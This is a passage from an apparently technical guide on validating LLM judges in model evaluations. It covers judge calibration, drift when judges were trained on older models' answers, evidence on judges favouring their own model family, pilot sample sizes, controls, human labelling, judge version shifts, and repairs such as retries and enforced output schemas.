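Here $\bar Y$ is the labelled share, $p_{\text{test}}$ and $p_{\text{cal}}$ are the judge's pass rates on the unlabelled and labelled answers, and $\lambda$ sets the judge's weight. With a poor judge, $\lambda$ moves towards zero and the estimate approaches $\bar Y$. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead in biology, but it overstated the lead and its interval missed the true figure.

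By the judge's scores, Gemma and Qwen answered 72% and 70% of the law questions correctly, but the true figures were 33% and 31%. The judge overrated both models by about the same amount, so its raw gap was almost exactly right, and an evaluator who checked only the ranking would have missed the error.

Comparing the two values of $J$ can show that a shared calibration is unsafe. In biology they differed by 0.29, and the 95% interval for the difference was well away from zero. In mathematics the interval included zero, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when it had practically none. Failing to find a difference in the judge's errors doesn't show that they are equal, and when two subjects are nearly tied, a small difference in those errors is enough to make one wrongly appear better.

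### Judges trained on older models' answers

A judge can also become less accurate because the subjects change. Some developers fine-tune judges, training them further on examples of good and bad judgements. These examples come from models that exist at the time, but the judge may later have to assess newer ones.

Singh and colleagues used three training methods to train three models as judges on about 70,000 pairs of answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems. Each pair contained one right and one wrong answer from the same model, and the judge had to pick the right one whichever came first, which random guessing would do 25% of the time. They trained one set of nine judges on answers from older, weaker models such as Gemma 2 9B, and another nine on answers from newer, stronger models such as Gemma 3 12B.

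All nine judges trained on the older answers were less accurate on the newer ones, by between 0.9 and 6.2 percentage points. The preprint of the same study, *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025), also gives results for the three judge models before any of this training. Their accuracy fell by 2.7, 3.0 and 4.7 points, and the average fall was about 3.5 points with or without the training. The trained judges therefore probably did worse because the newer models' answers were harder to judge, not because the judges had gone out of date. The mistakes in the newer answers were perhaps less obvious.

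Comparing the two sets of judges on the same answers gives better evidence that training becomes outdated. On the newer models' answers, the judges trained on newer examples were more accurate in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points and about 4 on average. On the older models' answers, they were only about 1 point less accurate on average. So a fine-tuned judge benefits from training on answers like those it will score. The newer models were also stronger, however, so the results don't separate the effect of a model's age from the effect of its strength.

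New questions were often a bigger problem than new subjects. Most of the judges were less accurate on questions that had not appeared in their training, by up to 10.2 points.

A judge without special training is also limited by whether it could have answered the question itself. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had experts mark 1,200 answers to questions about finance, mathematics and reasoning, then compared six models' answers and several judges' verdicts with the experts' marks. Without a correct reference answer, the judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions they had answered correctly themselves. On questions GPT-4o had got wrong, its agreement with experts about which of two answers was right fell from a kappa of 0.86 to 0.16 when its reference was its own answer. A judge is most likely to be wrong on a benchmark's hardest questions, which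 are often the ones that separate the best subjects.

### Do judges favour their own family?

If a judge scores subjects from its own model family more leniently, its errors predictably favor those subjects. If a Qwen judge scores Qwen's answers above other models' answers, that alone does not show this bias, because Qwen's answers may be better.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading that test can be. A judge from each of four families of open models compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, producing 9,312 verdicts. The answers from a judge's own family came from a different model in that family. By the obvious measure, the Qwen judge favoured its family by 16.0 percentage points and the Yi judge by −0.4. These figures closely followed the strength of each family's answers.

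The better comparison keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge. The table shows the support each family's answers received, counting a win in both orders as 100% and a split decision as 50%.

| Family of the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
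| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

All four judges favoured their own family, and Yi's preference was as large as Qwen's. The average preference was 6.7 points. For comparison, the typical gap between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot leaderboard, was about 1.1 points.

Familiarity may explain much of the preference. The judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to text from their own family as to text from others. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this difference, the estimated effect of family shrank by 61%, though they don't claim that familiarity causes the preference.

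These judges performed poorly in other respects. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons, and the panel agreed with human consensus on only 57.1% of the items that had one. The researchers also dropped a fifth judge, Falcon 40B, partly because it declared a tie 88.5% of the time, although ties count as valid verdicts. The models are old, and newer judges may behave differently.

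Other studies give weaker evidence of the same effect. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, analysed 7,489 verdicts. After adjusting for how strict each judge was and how often each subject failed, it found that judges were modestly less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from their own model family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle both images and text. It paired Qwen-based judges with other Qwen-based models, and the judge favoured its relative in 9 of the 12 pairings. If each pairing were a coin toss, 9 or more would show this preference about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence.

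Much of the other research concerns a judge's preference for its own answers, which is a narrower question. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found this preference in medical evaluations by comparing how each judge ranked its own answers with how outside judges ranked them. The Qwen model's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements, but Qwen still ranked them higher than the other judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced the preference, so hiding the names is unlikely to remove it.

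Some of what looks like favouritism is a lack of ability. A judge that got a question wrong may vote for its own wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, and it might vote for another model's wrong answer for the same reason. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two causes by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. On one set of open-ended questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own worse answers an average 39.1% chance of being the better of the two, only 6.8 points more than it gave other models' worse answers. Across experiments that reproduced four earlier studies, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant after this check. Some preferences remained, and Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own worse answers by 22.9 points on the same open-ended questions.

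Two recent tests found no clear preference for a model's own text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 choices in which five models picked between a human's and a model's description of the same product, paper or film. The models generally preferred model-written text, but they chose their own only 1.9 points more often than expected, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The estimate was slightly negative for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models from the same company. The study could reliably detect only a preference of about 3.4 points or more, so a smaller one remains possible. Choosing between a human's text and a model's is also a different task from ranking two models.

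*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* ran the other test, using three judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It checked whether a judge was more likely to pass an answer that the other two had failed when the answer came from a model made by the judge's own company, and found no meaningful difference. These judges are newer, but their task was much narrower. They could accept an answer only if it matched a listed one apart from capitals, hyphens and spacing, which left little room for preference.

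Favouritism may depend on how much freedom the judge has, which would help reconcile these results. Judges showed the clearest family preference when choosing the better of two open-ended answers, and none when checking short answers against a list. This explanation is plausible, but no study here varied the task while keeping the judges and subjects the same.

Differences unrelated to family can be larger. One of Fiedler's judges, Gemma 4 31B, came from the same family as one of the subjects, Gemma 3. In biology, Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points ahead of Qwen, but Gemma 4 put it 11.5 points behind. Mistral Large, which was related to neither subject, put it 12.7 points behind. Both judges passed 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct answers and more than 97% of Qwen's. Something in Gemma 3's biology answers made correct reasoning hard to recognise, even for a judge from its own family.

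## How can compatibility be tested before an evaluation?

The dependable way to find compatibility problems is to pilot the judge on a sample of the answers it will have to score. In one case, two judges each rejected a quarter of Gemma 3's correct biology answers, which nobody could have predicted from the models' names. A small team can run the pilot in stages.

| Stage | Answers from each subject | What it can reveal |
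|---|---|---|
| First look | 10, chosen at random | A judge that fails on most of the subject's answers |
| Awkward cases | 10 to 20, chosen deliberately | Kinds of answer that cause failures |
| Valid-rate | 59 or more, chosen at random | Whether the valid-rate is high enough |
| Controls | 20 or more of known quality | Scores that don't respond to quality |
| Human labels | Often 200 or more | Whether the scores are accurate enough |

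The cheap stages come first, so a team doesn't pay people to label answers for a judge that can't return scores.

### Which answers to use

The test answers should come from every subject in the evaluation, generated with the final settings. Examples written by the team tend to be short and tidy, without the stray markup or long digressions that cause failures. If the evaluation compares conditions, such as reasoning on and off, each subject needs a separate sample for each condition. With 59 answers per sample, five subjects under three conditions require 15 samples and 885 calls to the judge.

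Candidate judges can be tested on archived answers before an evaluation. Cahyono (2026) did this in *Remembered as Brief*, a study of what AI assistants leave out once they have stored a user's preferences. He chose two judges after trying them on 40 archived answers. Each agreed with a third model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 91% of the points to be marked. However, the answers came from an earlier version of the benchmark with at least one different subject, so the check was weak evidence about how the judges would treat the final subjects.

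Most of the sample should be random, because only a random sample gives a fair estimate of the valid-rate. It should also cover different questions, since 59 attempts at one question provide little evidence about the others. But a random sample can miss rare problems. If 2% of a subject's answers contain a table, there is a 30% chance that 59 random answers will include no tables.

The test should cover awkward cases, including the subject's longest answers, its refusals, and any answers that contain code, a second language or a sensitive topic. The team can use the refusals to check that the judge scores them as the rubric requires and that the parser doesn't mistake the judge's phrase "the subject refused" for a refusal by the judge. The team should count these cases separately, because including them in the valid-rate would make the judge look worse than it is.

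### Running the judge and reading its replies

The pilot has to use the same judge version, prompt template, parser, provider and token limits as the evaluation. Xu and colleagues, for example, gave their judges 16 tokens for a bare score but 512 when the judge reasoned first, so a pilot with one limit wouldn't test the other.

For each call, the team should save the full prompt, the raw reply, the reason the reply ended, the token counts and the parser's result. It should record first attempts before any retries. The results fit in a table with a row for each subject and a column for each outcome: valid score, answer missing from the prompt, judge refusal, reply cut off, malformed output and technical fault.

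Someone should then read every failure. With 59 answers per subject this takes an hour or two at most, and it usually shows whether the problem lies in the answer, the judge or the parser.

It is also worth reading roughly twenty replies per subject that did produce a score, to check that the parser recorded what the judge meant. If the parser misreads one reply in ten, a sample of twenty will include at least one mistake 88% of the time. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* parsed every raw reply a second time before checking the judge against humans and testing it on difficult cases.

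### How many answers does the valid-rate need?

Ten answers are enough to detect a disaster. In the constructed case, the judge's valid-rate for subject B was 9%. The chance that it scores at most two of ten random answers is

$$0.91^{10} + 10(0.09)(0.91^9) + 45(0.09^2)(0.91^8) \approx 0.95$$

So a pilot of ten answers would leave at least eight unscored about 95% of the time. That result would be practically impossible for subject A, which has a valid-rate of 97%.

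Scoring ten of a subject's answers without a failure is only limited evidence that a judge is compatible with that subject. A judge that fails on a fifth of the answers will still score ten in a row about 11% of the time.

To show that the valid-rate exceeds some level $r$, suppose that it is only $r$ and ask how often a perfect pilot would happen by luck. With $n$ independent answers, the chance is $r^n$. For 95% confidence this has to be at most 0.05, so

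$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln r}$$

For $r = 0.95$, the test needs 59 answers, and the judge must score all of them. Showing a rate above 90% takes 29 answers without a failure, above 98% takes 149, and above 99% takes 299.

A test that allows no failures needs few answers, but it often rejects acceptable judges. The judges in Xu and colleagues' tests normally had failure rates of 1% to 3%, and a judge with a true valid-rate of 98% would fail the 59-answer test 70% of the time. A test with a larger sample can allow a few failures and still give 95% confidence that the valid-rate is above 95%.

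| Answers | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 98% | Chance of passing if it is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% | 76% |
| 181 | 4 | 70% | 96% |

Calls to a judge are usually cheap enough that the largest of these sample sizes is the sensible choice. The team must decide on the number of answers before it starts, because adding more after a failure until the total looks acceptable makes a poor judge more likely to pass.

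These sample sizes apply to each subject separately, because a pooled rate can hide a subject whose answers the judge mostly cannot score. If the judge scores every answer from nineteen subjects but only 9% from a twentieth, the pooled rate is still above 95%. A pooled pilot of 59 answers would include only about three from the failing subject, and failures among them could easily be mistaken for random errors.

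### Controls

A control is an answer whose correct score the team already knows. Controls can reveal when a judge returns readable scores that don't reflect the quality of the answers, and they need little or no human labelling.

The simplest controls are clearly good and clearly bad answers. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tried its judge on two small samples before a full run on questions about Indian financial regulation. The judge had to accept the first sample, which contained correct answers that a strict matching rule had rejected for their format, and reject the second, which contained answers that were wrong in substance. In the full run, a judge also scored the answers that the strict rule had accepted, which was necessary to measure how often it rejected them.

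Some studies already include a control that tests the judge. *The Model Organism Lottery* used a judge to detect odd habits, such as bringing up submarines, that researchers had trained into small models. It also ran the judge on models without that training, using unrelated prompts, and the judge reported the habits in only 0.02% of responses. This is good evidence that the judge rarely raised false alarms on such text, but it can't show whether the judge missed real cases.

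Small edits to real answers make harder controls. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proposes that a judge should keep its verdict when an edit preserves the substance and change it when an edit alters the substance. Seven judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts but only 0.319 for changing them. They were better at detecting edits that broadened a claim than edits that made it more certain. So a judge might catch a change from "some patients improve" to "most patients improve" but miss one from "may improve" to "will improve".

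The team can also keep the answer unchanged and reverse the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of grading rubrics, did this for 1,000 medical conversations. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of LLaMA's. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed rubrics, and some may have been faulty despite a manual check. Still, the verdict flipped about twice as often for LLaMA as for Gemma, so controls should include edited answers from every subject.

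### Comparing the judge with people

Controls are usually more clear-cut than ordinary answers, so a judge that passes them may still misjudge many of the answers in the evaluation. NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators validate automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

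The people who label the answers should not know which subject wrote them or what score the judge gave. Ideally, two people label each answer separately, since their disagreements show how much agreement to expect from a judge. Formatting may still reveal which subject wrote an answer, but removing it could remove the cause of the judge's mistakes.

Measuring a judge's error rates takes more answers than measuring its valid-rate, because each error rate depends on only some of them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates sensitivity from the truly correct answers in the labelled sample and specificity from the truly incorrect ones. In the web-browsing study *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), the judge agreed with people on 48 of 50 answers. But people had marked only seven of the 50 as correct, so a judge that marked every answer incorrect would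 have agreed with them on 43. The study's judge passed six of the seven correct answers, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%.

For an error rate measured on $n$ answers, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$w = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the sensitivity or specificity. If $p$ is about 0.9, a margin of 10 percentage points takes about 35 answers and a margin of 5 points takes about 140. If the subject is right 60% of the time, a random sample has to contain about 230 answers to include 140 good ones, and 350 to include 140 bad ones.

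The total is for one subject, and Fiedler advises against reusing its error rates for another subject without a justification.

An overall agreement rate can also hide a weak part of the rubric. In *ATOD* (2026), a test of AI assistants, one author checked 2,880 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94.0%. The two agreed only 81.6% of the time on whether an assistant's unprompted suggestion was helpful, but those decisions were less than 7% of the total, so they barely affected the overall rate.

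The judge should score the labelled sample more than once. When Cahyono repeated his small check, agreement ranged from 88% to 95%. With a pass mark of 90%, the same judge would have passed or failed depending on the run.

### When several ratings are reasonable

An answer often has more than one reasonable score, but everything above assumes that only one is correct. For example, a sarcastic comment may be insulting if meant seriously and harmless if meant as a joke. A person might consider both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable, but most labelling forms accept only one.

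Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this a forced choice and compare it with a response set, in which people select every rating they find reasonable. The forced choice loses information. Suppose 40% of people think that only "toxic" is reasonable, 30% that only "not toxic" is, and 30% that both are. If those in the last group choose at random, the result is

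$$0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.55$$

or 55% for "toxic". The result would be the same if 55% firmly believed that the comment was toxic, 45% firmly believed that it wasn't, and nobody was torn. Yet 70% of people in the first group find "toxic" reasonable, compared with 55% in the second.

A judge can see an answer the same way people do and still pick a different label when forced to choose one. For example, both may see a comment as borderline, but people usually pick "not toxic" while the judge usually picks "toxic". A judge can also pick the same labels as people for different reasons.

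Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks and found that validating judges with forced choices could lead an evaluator to select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen with response sets. Their datasets contained only people's forced choices, so they had to assume a range of possible response sets. The size of the effect in practice is therefore uncertain, but the judges clearly differed in how they handled borderline cases.

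The easiest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell human labellers and LLM judges to use it when either rating would be reasonable. Where that isn't possible, labellers can select all the ratings they would accept, called a response set. If a team has already collected forced-choice ratings, it can collect both kinds of rating for a small part of the sample. In Guerdan and colleagues' experiments, 100 items with both kinds of rating worked almost as well as response sets for every item.

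When an evaluation compares subjects, the pilot should record how the judge resolves borderline answers from each subject, as well as whether people would accept its scores. If the judge resolves every borderline answer in subject A's favor and none in subject B's, A gains an unfair lead even though each score is defensible.

### Setting the pass mark

The pass mark should depend on the claim the evaluation is meant to support. If the team expects one subject to beat another by 30 percentage points ($d = 0.30$), the worst-case formula $1/(1+d)$ requires a valid-rate above 77%. For an expected gap of 2 points, the requirement rises to 98%, so a judge that passes for the first comparison could fail for the second.

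Suppose a team plans to report only gaps of 10 points or more between subjects, and it wants scoring problems to account for at most 5 of those points. It could divide that allowance as follows:

- Missing scores may shift the gap by about 2 points. This requires a valid-rate of at least 98% for each subject, which takes a pilot of 149 answers from each with no failures.
- Differences in the judge's accuracy may create a gap of 3 points between equally good subjects. This holds if the judge's sensitivity and specificity each differ by no more than 3 points from one subject to the other.

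The accuracy requirement is much more expensive to check. To measure a difference between two subjects within a margin $w$, when the error rates are around 90%, the number of good answers needed from each subject is about

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{w^2} \approx \frac{0.69}{w^2}$$

and the team needs as many bad ones. For a margin of 3 points, that is about 770 of each, or more than 1,500 labelled answers per subject, and even then the measured difference has to be close to zero. A margin of 10 points takes only about 70 of each. A small team will often have to settle for the wider margin and limit itself to claims about larger gaps.

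There is no universal threshold for compatibility. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". DeShong and colleagues counted missing scores by judge and metric in their audit. Without setting a fixed number, they propose keeping a judge if its agreement with experts can't be distinguished from the experts' agreement with each other.

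That rule requires no more of a judge than people can achieve. But a small sample makes almost any two figures hard to distinguish, so a judge can pass a careless pilot more easily than a careful one. A safer rule is to require evidence that the judge is good enough, and to collect more data if the result is unclear.

Before running the judge, the team should write down its pass marks and what it will do if the result is unclear. If it changes the template after a failed pilot, it should test the new version on fresh answers, because the old ones may have shaped the change. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. A judge with a true valid-rate of exactly 95% has a 5% chance of passing one 59-answer test, but a 22% chance of passing at least one of five tests. NAAIMES recommends recording each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, which at least lets readers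 see how many attempts the team made.

### A scorer that failed its test

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) followed the stricter rule in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* and gave up two of their three hypotheses as a result. They wanted to know whether models had memorised solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs. They described a bug to GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V4-Flash, named a file that needed changing, and asked for the key code. They then used a fixed rule to search the output for an exact copy of a distinctive line from the accepted solution. They repeated this with similar bugs outside the benchmark.

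The scorer gave all 168 outputs a valid score. It found a copied line in 3 of them and none in the other 165.

So few positives could mean that the models rarely reproduced the solutions, or that the scorer missed cases where they did. To find out, two of the researchers independently labelled a sample of outputs from each model. Each sample included every output flagged by the scorer or by a looser rule, the 15 others most similar to the solution, and 20 chosen at random from the rest. This finds more of the rare positives than a purely random sample would.

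| Subject | Outputs with usable labels | Positive according to people | Found by the scorer | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38 | 3 | 1 | 0.01 to 0.91 |

For GPT-4.1, each randomly chosen output stood for 3.2 outputs, and every other output counted once. The scorer's weighted sensitivity was 0.19, lower than the simple one in three, because one of the positives it missed was in the random group:

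$$\frac{1}{1 + 1 + 3.2} = 0.19$$

The scorer also marked as positive two DeepSeek outputs that people judged negative. It had marked none as positive in a control where the researchers compared outputs with solutions to different bugs, but that control was too easy to reveal the false positives.

Yang and colleagues had set no numerical pass mark, but they had required positive evidence that the scorer was sensitive enough, and an inconclusive result would not count. They therefore left unresolved whether models reproduce benchmark solutions more often than others, and a related hypothesis about how reproducing a solution compares with finding the right file. They called the outcome "a measurement failure, not evidence that solution reproduction is rare".

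The decision was right, though the test was unlikely to lead to a different one. Even if the scorer had found all three GPT-4.1 positives, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would have started at 0.29. Showing a sensitivity above 80% takes at least 14 positives, even if the scorer finds every one. Setting a pass mark in advance would have exposed this problem before anyone labelled an output. The labellers also knew which model and group each output came from, and the researchers accept that this may have biased the labellers towards agreeing with the scorer.

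### The AI Security Institute's framework

A pilot produces scores from several graders, human and automatic, on answers from several subjects. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) presents a way to analyse these scores together, using the same data to estimate how good each subject is and how each grader behaves.

The method gives each answer a position $\phi$ on a hidden scale of quality:

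$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{subject}} + \beta_{\text{grader, subject}}$$

The first term is a baseline. The next two describe how generous the grader is in general and how good the subject is. The last describes how much more or less generous the grader is towards this subject than it is in general, so it is the most useful term for testing compatibility.

On a scale from 1 to 10, cutpoints $c_1$ to $c_9$ divide the hidden scale into ten scores. The chance of a score no higher than $j$ satisfies

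$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score} \le j)}{P(\text{score} > j)} = c_j - \phi$$

Raising $\phi$ by $\delta$ multiplies the odds of exceeding any given score by $e^{\delta}$. The analysis is Bayesian, so it returns a range of plausible values for each term. If the judge's term for a subject is clearly below a human grader's, the judge is probably harsher on that subject than it should be.

Evaluators can also use the framework to set a pass mark. The evaluator chooses a range of differences too small to matter, called a region of practical equivalence, and accepts the judge if all the plausible values fall inside it. Dubois and colleagues mention a common choice of −0.18 to 0.18 on this scale. A shift of 0.18 multiplies the odds by 1.2, so if 60% of a subject's answers deserved a score above 7, the judge would give 64% such a score. The evaluator still has to choose a range that suits the claim, because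 that shift may be harmless in a comparison with a 20-point gap but is too large for one with a 2-point gap.

Another use of the method is to separate bias from noise. Two graders who rank answers identically may appear to disagree badly if one always scores two points lower. The method can remove each grader's general harshness and recalculate agreement. If agreement rises sharply, most of the disagreement was a constant offset, which affects all subjects alike.

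All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how real judges behave. Cahyono's results, which come from real judges, contain a pattern the method could measure. His GPT-5.6 Luna judge found 62% of the required points in answers from GPT-6 Luna, a model in its own family, while a Qwen judge found 82%. For the other subjects, the gap was only 12 to 18 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Luna was therefore stricter than the Qwen judge overall, and most so with the model in its own family, but without human labels we can't tell which judge was more accurate.

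The framework doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. In the simulated example of a judge favouring its own model, the ranges partly overlapped, and Dubois and colleagues say a firm conclusion would need more data. The statistical model also leaves out answers the judge failed to score. An evaluator could fit a similar model with "valid" or "not valid" as the outcome, to see whether failures depend on the subject after allowing for the question. The institute's plain-language summary, *LLM judges on trial*, links to free code for the published models.

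### When to repeat the test

Of the changes that can make a pilot's result out of date, an upgrade to the judge is probably the easiest to overlook.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. The change from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 would have passed any test of valid rate, the share of replies the parser can read, since the parser read all 252 replies they checked. But the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. If a team had used the scores to select the top 30% of proposals, the version change would have altered 59% of its selection. The judge's written comments were still specific to each proposal, so reading a few replies might not have revealed the problem either.

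The failure also depended on the task and the wording of the prompt. The same version could still tell good from bad in code reviews, and paraphrasing the prompt restored some of the variation in its scores for the proposals. A successful pilot on one task is therefore weak evidence that the judge will work on another.

Zhang and Yang suggest keeping a fixed set of answers and making about 200 calls on them before adopting a new judge. The evaluator checks whether the scores have bunched together, then whether the ranking has changed more than it does between two runs of the old judge, and finally whether only the average has moved. The set should include ordinary answers as well as constructed ones. On constructed examples, Gemma 4 looked clearly stricter than Gemma 3, but on ordinary proposals the difference was about a third as large and could have been due to chance.

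Because the saved answers don't change, any shift in their scores beyond the usual variation between runs must come from the judge or the software around it. This is useful when a subject's results change during a long project and nobody knows whether the subject or the judge caused the change. Even a small edit to the judge's instructions can leave some answers without a score. When *Who Drifted* (2026) made a judge's instructions stricter, a content filter blocked 3 of 1,498 answers in one dataset and 1 of 1,498 in another.

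Some changes require repeating only part of the pilot. After a change to the parser, the team can run the new code on the saved replies without calling the judge. A new subject needs its own sample, but the others don't need retesting. A new judge, template or token limit requires a new valid-rate test on every subject, then the controls and at least some of the human-labelled answers. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so in a long evaluation it makes sense to rescore the fixed set about once a week and again just before the final run.

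## What can be done when a judge fails the test?

The team can usually tell from the logs of a failed pilot where the scores went missing, and most causes are easy to fix. But a fix can change the scores of answers the judge could already score. The team should therefore apply it to every subject and score them all again, even if only one subject needed it.

| Repair | Failure it addresses | What it may distort |
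|---|---|---|
| Remove the subject's reasoning before judging | The judge grades the reasoning or runs out of room | An answer that appears only in the reasoning is lost |
| Raise the length limit | Answers or verdicts that stop too early | A subject with a higher limit than the others has an advantage |
| Force replies into a fixed schema | Malformed output | The judge must give a score even when it has no basis for one |
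| Retry | Dropped connections and other passing faults | Repeated attempts can favour one kind of verdict |
| Loosen the parser | Clear verdicts in an unexpected format | The parser may pick up text that isn't a verdict |
| Use a second model to extract the answer | Answers or verdicts that no fixed rule can find | The second model may supply an answer of its own |
| Replace the judge | Refusals, and errors that survive the other repairs | Every score may shift |

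### Reasoning traces and length limits

The first two repairs can recover many lost points. One benchmark in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, the audit of cybersecurity tests, stopped a subject's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 begins with its reasoning, so the software cut it off before it answered, and it scored 0.0%. The researchers removed the stop, allowed enough tokens for the reasoning to finish, and stripped the reasoning before extracting the answer. The score rose to 85.9%. They made all three changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each one contributed.

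Stripping the subject's reasoning works only if the software can tell where the reasoning ends. Stripping also deletes any answer that the subject gave while reasoning and never repeated. That loss is fair if the task asked for a final answer, but stripping makes no sense if the evaluation is meant to grade the reasoning.

Another benchmark in the audit limited each subject's response to five tokens. GPT-5.4's provider required a limit of at least 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The parser searched the error messages for answer letters, and accidental matches gave the model a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

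Raising the judge's limit doesn't change the subjects' answers, but raising one subject's limit means generating new answers from every subject at that same limit.

### Why a retry often fails again

A judge running at temperature 0 will nearly always repeat its mistake if the prompt and settings are the same. A retry helps if the connection dropped, but rarely if the judge refused, ran out of tokens or used the wrong format.

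Some causes of failure persist at any temperature. In *STEMGym* (2026), an electron microscopy benchmark, GPT-5 mini could not reliably produce the required output within 1,024 tokens. The software retried under the same limit, and every retry failed the same way.

A better retry changes something that could have caused the failure. In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested ways to make models follow an organisation's values. For part of the study, they planned to retry malformed verdicts with a limit of 512 tokens instead of 256, then with a reminder about the format, and to stop the evaluation if the error persisted. No verdict in the final test of those models needed a retry.

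The retry can also tell the model what was wrong. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, asked nine models for JSON that met detailed requirements and sent each failed reply back with the error message. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrapped all 475 of its first attempts in a code fence, so they all failed. After one error message 240 passed, and a total of 451 had passed by the fourth attempt. The other 24 still failed after four attempts because one of their text fields was too long. It had been too long from the start, but the first error message mentioned only unreadable JSON because the fence had kept the software from checking the contents.

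These models were answering questions, not judging, but a judge's reply can have two faults in the same way. Verma suggests removing the fence, checking what is inside, and putting any remaining error in the retry message, though he didn't test whether this would reduce failures. On a retry, a judge may also change its verdict along with its format. If a person can read the verdict in the failed reply, the team should check that it matches the new one.

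Sometimes a judge fails because the requirement is too strict. Of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 28 failures under Verma's original rules, 18 broke only a length limit, mostly by a small margin. All 18 passed when Verma checked the same saved replies against looser limits. An evaluator who needs only a score has no reason to reject it because the accompanying explanation is 260 characters long instead of 250.

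### Forcing the judge to give a score

Software can enforce a schema by blocking every token that would break it. Let $p(t)$ be the probability that the judge gives to token $t$, and $m$ the total probability of the permitted tokens. After blocking the rest, the software rescales what remains:

$$q(t) = \frac{p(t)}{m}$$

Suppose the subject's answer is blank and the judge would normally write "There is nothing to assess." It assigns a probability of 98% to "There", 1.2% to "3" and 0.8% to "7". If the schema permits only a number, $m$ is 0.02, and the probabilities become 60% for "3" and 40% for "7". At temperature 0, the judge always returns 3. This score is valid and repeatable, but it doesn't measure the quality of the answer.

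*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls $m$ the "feasible mass" and uses it to explain how far a forced format distorts a model's output. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between the forced and original probabilities, equals $-\ln m$. It is 0.05 if the judge had a 95% chance of writing a permitted token without being forced, and 3.9 in the example. For a judge that replies with a single number, $m$ is the numeric mass that some evaluators already check before they accept a score calculated from probabilities.

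The simplest safeguard is to include "cannot score" among the values the judge can return. Another is to let the judge write freely before it gives a score. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, a model first drafts an answer without restrictions, then writes the structured version with the draft in its context. On school math problems, this raised the share of answers that were both correct and correctly formatted from 15.2% to 39.0% for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 49.4% to 73.9% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

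Those models were solving problems, and they were much smaller than most judges. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a rigid format burdens models with fewer than three billion parameters more, because following it takes up more of their capacity. It warns of "*wrong answer, valid schema*". A large judge may lose little, but the team can check by running it twice on the same answers, once with the format requested and once with it enforced. If both verdicts on an answer are readable but differ, the schema is changing the judge's decisions. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) makes the same comparison for models answering questions.

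A forced format can also make scores coarser. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the judge gave scores in round numbers once the software enforced a schema. If the pass mark is 50, a judge that rounds 48 to 50 turns a fail into a pass.

### Reading replies more generously

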